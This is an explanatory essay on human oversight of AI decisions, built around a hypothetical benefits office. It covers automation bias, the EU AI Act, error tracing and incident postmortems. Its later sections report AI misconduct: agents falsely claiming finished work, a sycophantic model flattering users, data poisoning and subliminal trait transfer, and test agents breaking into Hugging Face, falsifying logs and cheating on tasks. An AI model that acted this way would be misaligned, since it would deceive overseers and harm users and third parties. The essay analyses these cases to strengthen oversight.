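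### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check each output properly. If a hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and a proper check takes half an hour, checking them all takes 500 hours a day, or about 67 caseworkers working seven and a half hours each. An office with 67 caseworkers to spare would have little reason to buy the system. If the office has ten, each caseworker signs 100 claims a day and has four and a half minutes per claim. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Hindi reports in *Green* (2025).

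She also needs *competence*, which can fade. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who only monitors a process may become an inexperienced one. A caseworker who joined after the office adopted the system may never have decided a claim without it.

A screen can easily deprive a caseworker of *independent information*. If it shows the income that the system read from a payslip, but not the payslip, she can't tell whether the system misread it. Her own judgement can lose its independence too. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes how staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, felt tempted to change their own risk estimates to match the software's.

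Formal *authority to override* can still be hard to use. If approving a proposal takes one click, overriding it takes a page of written reasons, and the manager counts how many files each caseworker clears, most caseworkers will soon learn to approve proposals rather than override them.

Finally, she needs *a way to stop or reverse the action*. If the office's computer ends payments as soon as it records a refusal, a caseworker who notices the mistake a week later can restore the money but can't undo an eviction. A short delay before refusals take effect would help, as would a way to pause all claims of a type that keeps going wrong.

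In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public bodies should put such things in the contract. Otherwise the supplier decides, and oversight may be "technically present but practically unusable". They suggest clauses on overrides, training and workload, followed by tests with representative users before the system goes live. They have no data on whether this works, but the office could easily try it by giving ten caseworkers a normal day's files with some wrong proposals planted among them, then counting how many of these they catch and how many right proposals they overturn.

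### How a reliable system makes people careless

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, sometimes even when it contradicts what the person can see. It is closely related to *complacency*, in which a person stops monitoring a system because she assumes it will work.

Both problems get worse as a system improves, up to a point. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a caseworker has to read 50 files on average to come across one error, which takes 25 hours at half an hour per file. If she signs everything unread, she is right 98% of the time and rarely hears about the errors, so her complacency is a fairly natural response to what she sees.

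Research on pilots, drivers and plant operators supports this account. People tend to detect more failures when a machine is visibly unreliable, and fewer when they have other work to do while monitoring a machine they trust. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and training doesn't help much. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could no longer watch effectively for rare events after about half an hour. More fundamentally, she noted that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, it can't expect a human to judge whether the computer did the task well.

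The danger is therefore greatest when a system is reliable enough for people to trust it but not reliable enough to work without them. A poor system keeps its users alert, and a nearly perfect one makes few errors for them to miss. In high-stakes work, an organisation can wait until a system is clearly better than skilled people before letting it make a decision. It can also divide the work so that the machine does only the parts at which it is clearly better and people have something absorbing to do. Using a weaker tool on purpose would also keep people alert, but it would give them more errors to catch.

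The system has to be better than people at each kind of claim, including those with handwritten payslips, which it got wrong half the time in the earlier example. An office that looked only at the overall success rate and withdrew its caseworkers would take them away from the claimants who most needed them. The comparison with pilots and plant operators is also inexact, because a caseworker opens a new file every few minutes. That may keep her more alert than watching a display would, although signing 100 similar files a day is probably not much better.

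The office could hide the system's proposal until the caseworker has entered her own decision. This keeps her judgment independent of the system's, but the system would save her no time if the office did this for every claim, so the office might do it for a random 20 claims a day. It could also plant known errors in her files, tell her when she misses one, and remove them before any letter goes out. She would then see errors more often than once in 50 files and get some feedback.

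### Wrong answers that look like right ones

A caseworker with four minutes may look for signs of error, such as hesitant wording or an oddly short answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested whether such signs exist in the small language model that Apple lets developers run on users' devices.

Researchers collected 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. The researchers measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to identify right answers from these features. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rate the right one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones,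 because it averaged about 99 for both.

The researchers tested a classifier instead of human readers and deliberately left out whether the content made sense. Someone who knows the answer to a question doesn't need to judge a response by its length. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched an accepted answer almost exactly, so they may have marked some right answers as wrong, which would make the two groups look more alike. This model also got most of the questions wrong, so the office can't infer much about a larger system from its error rate. But the result is a good reason not to let caseworkers judge proposals by how they sound.

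In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants were concerned about AI that is confidently wrong. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake is usually noticeable, for example because he left out an examination or sounds unsure. The surgeon added that an AI system may give a wrong answer with confidence, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

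Running the model several times revealed many of its errors. When Pandey and colleagues took several answers to each question and withheld the result if the answers disagreed, the rate of confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires extra runs, leaves more questions unanswered, and can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Still, a note on the file that the system had reached different results on the same claim would be a more useful guide for a caseworker than the system's tone.

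### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

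The result depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. One study they discuss used the same kind of screen and participants for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People improved on the AI's bird identifications but made its judgements of hotel reviews worse. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is worrying for the benefit office. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the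 AI's output, as the caseworkers do.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong. The similar pattern in their earlier analysis, which they did by hand, is reassuring.

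These averages cover very different tasks, from making decisions to writing, and none of them predicts what will happen in a particular office. They are also based only on the performance the researchers measured. An office may want a caseworker involved for other reasons, for example so that claimants can explain their circumstances to someone.

Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 result exploratory, because the studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

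Randomised experiments avoid that problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-rays.

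| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the damage by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have made no difference or even done slight harm. Even at the top of that range, they would have helped noticeably but not undone the damage. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough to protect a patient if the doctor doesn't notice the fault it reveals.

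Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Without AI, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

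Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this result is exploratory too. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. The 2026 result supports the division suggested earlier for the benefit office, where the system handles payslips and caseworkers handle questions of judgement.

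### When review adds errors

Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 proposals are wrong and the caseworkers correct 12 of them. They also overturn 5% of the 980 right proposals, which is 49. The office then sends out 8 + 49 = 57 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed anything. (The numbers here and in the rest of this calculation are invented.)

Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of those that caseworkers correct, and w the share of right proposals that they overturn. Review removes ce of the errors per claim and adds w(1 − e), so it reduces the total only if

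w < ce / (1 − e).

With e = 0.02 and c = 0.6, the limit is 0.012/0.98, or about 1.2%. Caseworkers who wrongly overturn more than 12 of the 980 correct proposals add more errors than they remove. Even if they caught every error, the limit would only be about 2%.

The same caseworkers can be useful with a poor system and harmful with a good one:

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Wrong decisions after review (c = 60%, w = 5%) | Highest w at which review breaks even |
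|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 100 | 85 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 57 | 1.2% |
| 5 | about 52 | 0.3% |

This may explain part of what Vaccaro and colleagues found. When the AI is much better than the person, most of the proposals the person could overturn are right.

Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, the caseworkers overrode 61 proposals and were right in 12 cases, or 20%. The office can estimate this share by carefully rechecking a sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors the system makes. With only 61 overrides a day, it could also ask a second caseworker to confirm each one before it takes effect.

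Complacent caseworkers would do less damage. If they corrected one error a day and overturned nothing else, 19 wrong decisions would remain. But the office would be paying ten people for that one correction, while telling every claimant that a person had reviewed the decision.

Counting errors also gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a wrongful grant. Suppose the caseworkers review only the system's 300 proposed refusals, which include 15 of the 20 errors. They correct 9 of these and overturn 5% of the 285 correct refusals, about 14. Wrongful refusals fall from 15 to 6 and wrongful grants rise from 5 to 19, so total errors rise from 20 to 25. Review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant. Many people would think it is, since a person who is wrongly refused can lose her home.

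Choosing which claims to review helps more clearly. In the earlier example, the 100 claims whose proposals the predictor rated most likely to be wrong contained 15 of the 20 errors. If the caseworkers review only those claims, and they fix 9 errors but overturn about 4 correct proposals, about 15 errors are left in total. They would probably do better, because they would also have ten times as long for each claim.

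### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments require human oversight without checking whether it works. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The supplier can then blame that person for the errors.

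Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its plans for human oversight work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process. The benefit office would have to publish the results of its test with planted errors and could not buy the system if its caseworkers missed most of the errors.

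If people with AI do better on average than people alone, decisions may improve even when the oversight is poor. That is a reasonable argument for using AI, but it doesn't show that people catch the AI's mistakes, which is what the policies promise. The experiments with biased AI mostly support Green on this point.

Another reply is that institutions can allow for human weakness. The legal scholar Johann Laux has argued that democracies already do this with officials, by limiting their powers and making them justify their decisions, and that similar principles could improve human oversight. This is compatible with much of what Green wants, since he objects to relying on untested oversight, not to involving people. The public bodies reviewing the justifications Green proposes could also become complacent, though they would at least be making one decision over several weeks instead of 100 a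 day.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than many such policies because it requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems *effectively*. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
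- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover much of what a caseworker needs, but they set no minimum time per claim and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Being aware of automation bias is also much easier than resisting it. The word "effectively" could still help claimants, because an office whose caseworkers missed nearly every planted error would struggle to argue that it had complied. It is not yet clear how strictly courts will read the word.

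The office doesn't have to comply yet. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply to systems like the office's from 2 August 2026, but the amending law took effect six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

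### Agents that take many small actions

If the system becomes an agent that takes 20 steps per claim, it performs 20,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each (an invented figure), a person would need about 167 hours to approve them all. Checking only the day's totals would be quicker, but the agent might have written to hundreds of landlords before anyone checked.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people do more of their oversight before and after the agent acts. Its main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a scheduling conflict or a late request. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising her students and would object to this pattern, but she couldn't have seen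 it in any single refusal.

In the proposed method, a person sets an agenda, the agent acts within it, and the person inspects the results and revises the agenda. For the benefit office, the agenda might contain

- **purposes:** decide claims correctly and get entitled people their money quickly
- **limits:** the agent may consult the tax register and ask claimants for documents, but may not contact landlords
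- **considerations:** a delay matters more when someone has no other income
- **triggers for handing over to a person:** two documents conflict, a claimant mentions eviction, or refusals in one district suddenly increase.

At the end of the week, the manager would look at many claims together. She might discover that the agent kept asking people with irregular work for one more document until they gave up. Each request could be reasonable on its own, so she would have to limit the number of requests.

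The method can fail at four points:

| Failure | Example in the benefit office | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager forgets to mention urgent cases | The manager |
| Translation | The supplier's software reduces "hardship" to a list of keywords | The supplier |
| Compliance | The agent writes to a landlord despite the limit | The supplier |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the records, or nobody can make sense of them | The manager if she skips the work, the supplier if the records are unusable |

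The manager may have to answer for harm that was not her fault. If she wrote a sensible agenda and inspected carefully, but the agent still harmed a claimant, she owes that claimant an account of what she did to prevent it. The supplier may also owe a full account of the same harm.

Critics could object that all this offers only an *illusion of control*, since an office could write an impressive agenda, hold an inspection every Friday and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. According to the proposal, an agenda that gives real reasons and records that people can compare with it don't prevent empty oversight, but they make it easier to recognise.

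To test for the illusion, the office can change one item in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as the tracking condition requires. It can also plant a violation in the week's records and see whether the inspector finds it. Inspectors are as prone to complacency as caseworkers, particularly if the agent has behaved well for months.

There are good reasons not to rely on this method yet. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the proposal cites a study in which some working agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An inspector therefore has to check the office's files as well as the agent's account. The proposal advises organisations that can't meet the conditions for such oversight to put off using high-risk agents until they can. It also analyses responsibility only for a single person in charge, and says that extending this to an institution would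 take further work. A benefit office is an institution, and its manager, its supplier and parliament may all want different things in the agenda.

An inspection on Friday comes too late to stop a letter the agent sent on Tuesday, so a person still needs to approve actions that are hard to undo before the agent takes them. The office should keep the number of these approvals small, because a caseworker who has to approve hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably end up approving them as automatically as she once signed the refusals.

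## Tracing a wrong output to its cause

Some wrong refusals will get past the caseworkers. In an invented case, the benefit system proposes to refuse a cleaner with two part-time jobs because her income is over the limit, and a caseworker approves the refusal. She appeals, and the tribunal finds that her income was £40 a month under the limit. The office pays her, but nobody knows yet whether the system misread a payslip, used last year's limit or went wrong in some other way, or how many other people the office has refused because of the same error.

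Error tracing takes six steps, and each depends on records that someone made before the error came to light.

| Step | What the investigator does | What the office or supplier must have logged |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learns that an output was wrong | Every proposal, the caseworker's decision and the result of any appeal, under one case number |
| Preserve | Copies the evidence before anyone deletes or overwrites it | Where each record is, when it expires and who has changed it |
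| Reproduce | Runs the same claim again and counts how often the error returns | The exact input, model version, instructions, settings and server software |
| Locate | Compares the failed run with good ones to find the part at fault | The documents retrieved, each tool's results, any written reasoning, the time and the server |
| Test | Changes one thing and runs the claim again | Earlier versions of everything that can change |
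| Assign | Works out who should have prevented the error | Who approved each change, what they knew and what the contract required of them |

An office that keeps only its final decisions can't get past the first step. But keeping everything means storing many payslips and bank statements, so the office must also decide who may open these records and when to delete them.

### Noticing the error and keeping the evidence

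The cleaner's appeal gives the investigator a particular file and a known right answer, but most errors come with neither. The office can find more cases by recording every wrong proposal that its caseworkers catch, much as aviation investigators study near-misses as well as crashes. A refusal that a caseworker stopped is just as informative as one the office sent, and its records are fresh.

A fault that makes many answers slightly worse is harder to notice than a wrongful refusal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company didn't investigate until late in the month. Its own tests hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated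 mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with a routine change in how they distributed requests among servers.

The engineers also couldn't see some of the bad answers they needed to examine, because Anthropic protects privacy by limiting its staff's access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The benefit office already holds the cleaner's file, but the supplier's engineers may have no right to read it. The investigator could give them a copy with a false name and address, as long as she checks that the copy still produces the error.

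To trace why a claim was refused, an investigator needs the version of the system that refused it as well as the original file. If the refusal happened in March and the supplier replaced the model in June, rerunning the claim in September tests a different system. Suppliers retire old models because running them costs money, so the contract should specify how long each version stays available for investigations.

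### Reproducing a fault that comes and goes

The investigator runs the cleaner's claim 200 times with the settings from the day of the refusal, and the system refuses it ten times. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The fault is still there, but it appears in only about 5% of runs. If she had stopped after five runs, she would have had a 77% chance of seeing no refusal and might have dismissed the original one as a fluke.

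The records show that the system's search software retrieved two pages of guidance for this claim. One gives the current income limit, and the other gives last year's, which was lower. She removes the old page, runs the claim 20 times and gets 20 grants. This proves little. If the page had nothing to do with the fault, she would still get 20 grants in a row with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

As with clean audit results, she can work out how many runs she needs for 95% confidence. The answer is 59, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05.

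Even 59 clean runs may be too few, because the 5% is an estimate. Ten refusals in 200 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 2.4% and 9%, and at 2.4% she would need about 125 clean runs. She would also need more runs if she tested several changes. If she tests six irrelevant changes with 20 runs each, there is a 93% chance that at least one will seem to have fixed the fault. With 59 runs each, the chance is still 26%, and she would need 93 runs each to get it below 5%.

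The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but the server software can make them dependent. One of the faults at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. An investigator who ran a claim 59 times in one session might therefore reach the same healthy server 59 times, and she would learn little more than from a single run. She should spread the runs over different sessions and times of day.

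If the system no longer refuses the claim once the old page is removed, she should put the page back and see whether the refusals return, because something else, such as the load on the servers, may have changed in the meantime.

She can save work by first making the fault more frequent. Suppose the system goes wrong on half the runs when the cleaner's income is only £5 under the limit. If a change had no effect on the fault, five correct runs in a row would happen only 3% of the time, so she can test suspected causes quickly on this version and then confirm the result on the original claim. If the system gives its proposal as a single word without reasoning first, the supplier may be able to read the probability of "refuse" directly from the model's output, which makes repeated runs mostly unnecessary. This doesn't work for a model that writes out long reasoning first, because the probability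 then depends on what it has just written.

Looking for a fault can change whether it appears. Another of the three faults at Anthropic was in the step that picks the next token. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper problem in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so depended on unrelated things, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

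The engineers confirmed that this fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, but reversed the change there as a sensible precaution. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 4 ever had the fault. If answers improve after such a reversal, the cause may be something else, particularly when engineers are repairing two other faults in the same few weeks.

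### Finding the layer at fault

None of those three faults was in a model's weights. A wrong output can start in any layer of the system, so the investigator must be able to change each layer separately.

| Layer | How it could have caused the refusal | One change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The scanner turns £810 into £910 | Type in the right figure |
| Retrieved material | The search returns last year's income limit | Remove the old page |
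| Instructions | A new line asks for strictness in borderline cases | Restore the earlier wording |
| Tools | The tax register returns the income of someone with the same name | Substitute the correct result |
| Serving software | A server sometimes drops the most probable token | Use the previous software version |
| Weights | The supplier's update made the model worse at adding two incomes | Use the previous model and leave the rest alone |
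| Training data | Old files contain many wrongful refusals of people with two jobs | Train again without those files |

It makes sense to begin with the quickest tests, since typing in a figure takes a minute, whereas retraining a model can take weeks. If the error began after a particular date, an investigator can also search the changes made since then. With 16 changes, she reverses eight and sees whether the error disappears, then repeats the process on the half that contains the cause. Four rounds are enough if a single change caused the error and the test in each round has enough runs.

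Often several changes cause the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later investigation, in spring 2026, into complaints about its programming tool. The engineers soon established that the models and the software serving them were working normally, and traced the complaints to three changes in the products built around the models. One had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour away, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it was doing things. The third was a new line in the system prompt that told the model to keep its text short.

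Each change affected different users from a different date, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither the company's tests nor its own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the lost-reasoning bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured what happened, a method called *ablation*. Weeks of earlier testing had shown no harm from the line about length, but one test in the broader set now used showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic doesn't say how much this score normally varies between identical runs, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. The company says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time can miss a fault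 of this kind, so the investigator should also restore the whole earlier prompt at once.

In the cleaner's case, suppose the refusals stop when the old guidance page is removed and return when it is restored. The page is then a cause, but perhaps not the only one. The system also had the correct page and followed it on 95% of runs, and an instruction to use the most recent guidance might have prevented the error just as well. Whether people call the old page or the missing instruction "the cause" depends partly on what they think should have been in place already.

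### Finding the faulty step among several agents

The search takes longer if the office uses several agents, such as one that reads the documents, one that queries the tax register and one that drafts the decision. The mistake appears in the draft, but the drafting agent may have worked correctly with a wrong figure from an earlier step.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the faulty step by reading the logs. They collected failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each task, people marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

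Later methods improved on this by having the model reason about causes. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), the model proposes a hidden cause and then a correction, and predicts how the task would have continued. This method found the right step in 47.5% of cases for automatically generated systems and 29.3% for hand-built ones. Newer models may do better, but an office shouldn't discipline a supplier or a caseworker based on a method with error rates this high.

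With all these methods, the investigator is guessing what a correction would have changed. If the office saved the state of the task after every step, she can often test it. She restores the state just before the suspected step, puts in the correct result and lets the agents continue from there. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the correction will usually raise the success rate rather than guarantee success. She therefore has to run the task several times with the correction and several times without it, and compare the success rates.

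Good logs may also let her find the error without a language model. She knows the cleaner's true income, so in a chain of 20 steps she can check whether the recorded figure was still right after step 10. If it was, she checks step 15, and if not, step 5. She can find the step where the figure went wrong in about five checks, provided it stayed wrong from then on. This works for a number with a known right value, but less well for a judgement that formed gradually as several agents influenced each other.

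### Causes in the training data

Training is the hardest layer to investigate because the direct test is expensive. To find out whether some old files caused an error, the supplier would have to retrain the model without them more than once, since two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

*Data attribution* methods estimate the result without the retraining. One family uses *influence functions*, an idea from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated change in the error on some test case when one removes training example z is

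(1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z lists how the model's error on example z changes with each weight, and g does the same for the test case. H describes how these lists change as the weights change. Roughly, an old file gets a high score if training on it pushed the weights in a direction that affects the model's output for the cleaner's claim.

A model with a billion weights would need an H with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. A few training texts influenced an output much more than the rest, but the influence was usually spread over far too many texts for a handful to explain the output. If, for example, 10,000 old decisions each pushed the model slightly towards refusing people with two jobs, no single file explains the refusals, and removing the ten most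 influential may change nothing.

The formula also assumes that training had settled at a minimum and that removing an example changes little, and neither is quite true of large networks. To check such methods, researchers train many small models on random parts of the data and compare the predicted outputs with the real ones. Older methods often show only a weak correlation. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported correlations above 0.9 with a method that calculates the effect of removing examples by working backwards through the entire training process. The method requires control over every step of training, and examining each output takes computation comparable to training the model again. A supplier could perhaps afford it for a small model fine-tuned on the office's old decisions, but not for the original training of a large language model.

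Training text that resembles a wrong output may not have caused it. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google compared ordinary keyword search with their attribution method, using a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but the attribution method was better at finding passages that influenced the model's answer about it. So an investigator who searches the training data for old refusals of cleaners will probably find some, but they may have had little to do with this refusal.

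A wrong output may come from training data that looks unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers in the same way. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers carried a pattern only a closely related model would pick up.

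Nobody reading those numbers would find any reference to owls. It therefore helps to record where each piece of training data came from, including which model wrote it. Suppliers often use one model to write training examples for another, and without that record an inherited fault would be almost impossible to trace.

A wrong output can also come from a small number of training documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Investigators could search the training data for the phrase if they knew it, but otherwise they would have to find those 250 documents among millions.

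### OpenAI's account of a flattering model

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI looked for the cause of a model's behavior in its training. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT chatbot. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version the next day.

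OpenAI looked for the cause among the changes combined in the update, which included better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training made highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

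This is plausible, but the company calls it an "early assessment". The return to the old version shows that the cause was somewhere in the update, but not which part. Finding the part would have required training versions that each left out one change, and the account reports no such experiment. Even that might not have been enough, since each change had seemed fine alone. Testing every combination of just five changes would take 32 training runs.

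The account is more conclusive about why nobody stopped the update. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. If the thumbs-up ratings did encourage flattery, a trial that relied largely on users' approval was a poor way to detect it.

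### Six days at OpenAI

In these investigations, a company examined its own work. Outsiders were able to investigate an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

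The two sides agreed beforehand on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

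METR had planned to stay two days. During that visit it worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen them and pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 records. To check what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action behind each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This is a good method for any investigator who has to rely on someone else's selection of evidence, and the benefit office could use it on its supplier's logs.

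The investigators estimate that over 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out that an agent had altered its records in ways they had missed. An organisation that runs agents should therefore keep its logs where the agents can't write to them.

The investigators also had far too much to read, since a single record could run to millions of tokens. METR left most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the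 break-in had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating its own conduct. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

METR concluded that the test had contributed to the incident, because many of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The records support that conclusion. But OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Investigators therefore couldn't run the most useful experiment, which was to give the same model solvable tasks and see whether the behaviour disappeared. They also couldn't investigate what in its training had made it respond to impossible tasks in this way.

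As Goyal and colleagues note, this was the only external investigation of the incident. METR took no payment and states that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. By contrast, Anthropic's engineers could change the code and run it again, so they confirmed most of their causes, but readers have to take their word for it. An investigation could be independent and still test causes by experiment if outsiders chose the experiments and supervised the company's engineers in running them.

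### From the cause to the people responsible

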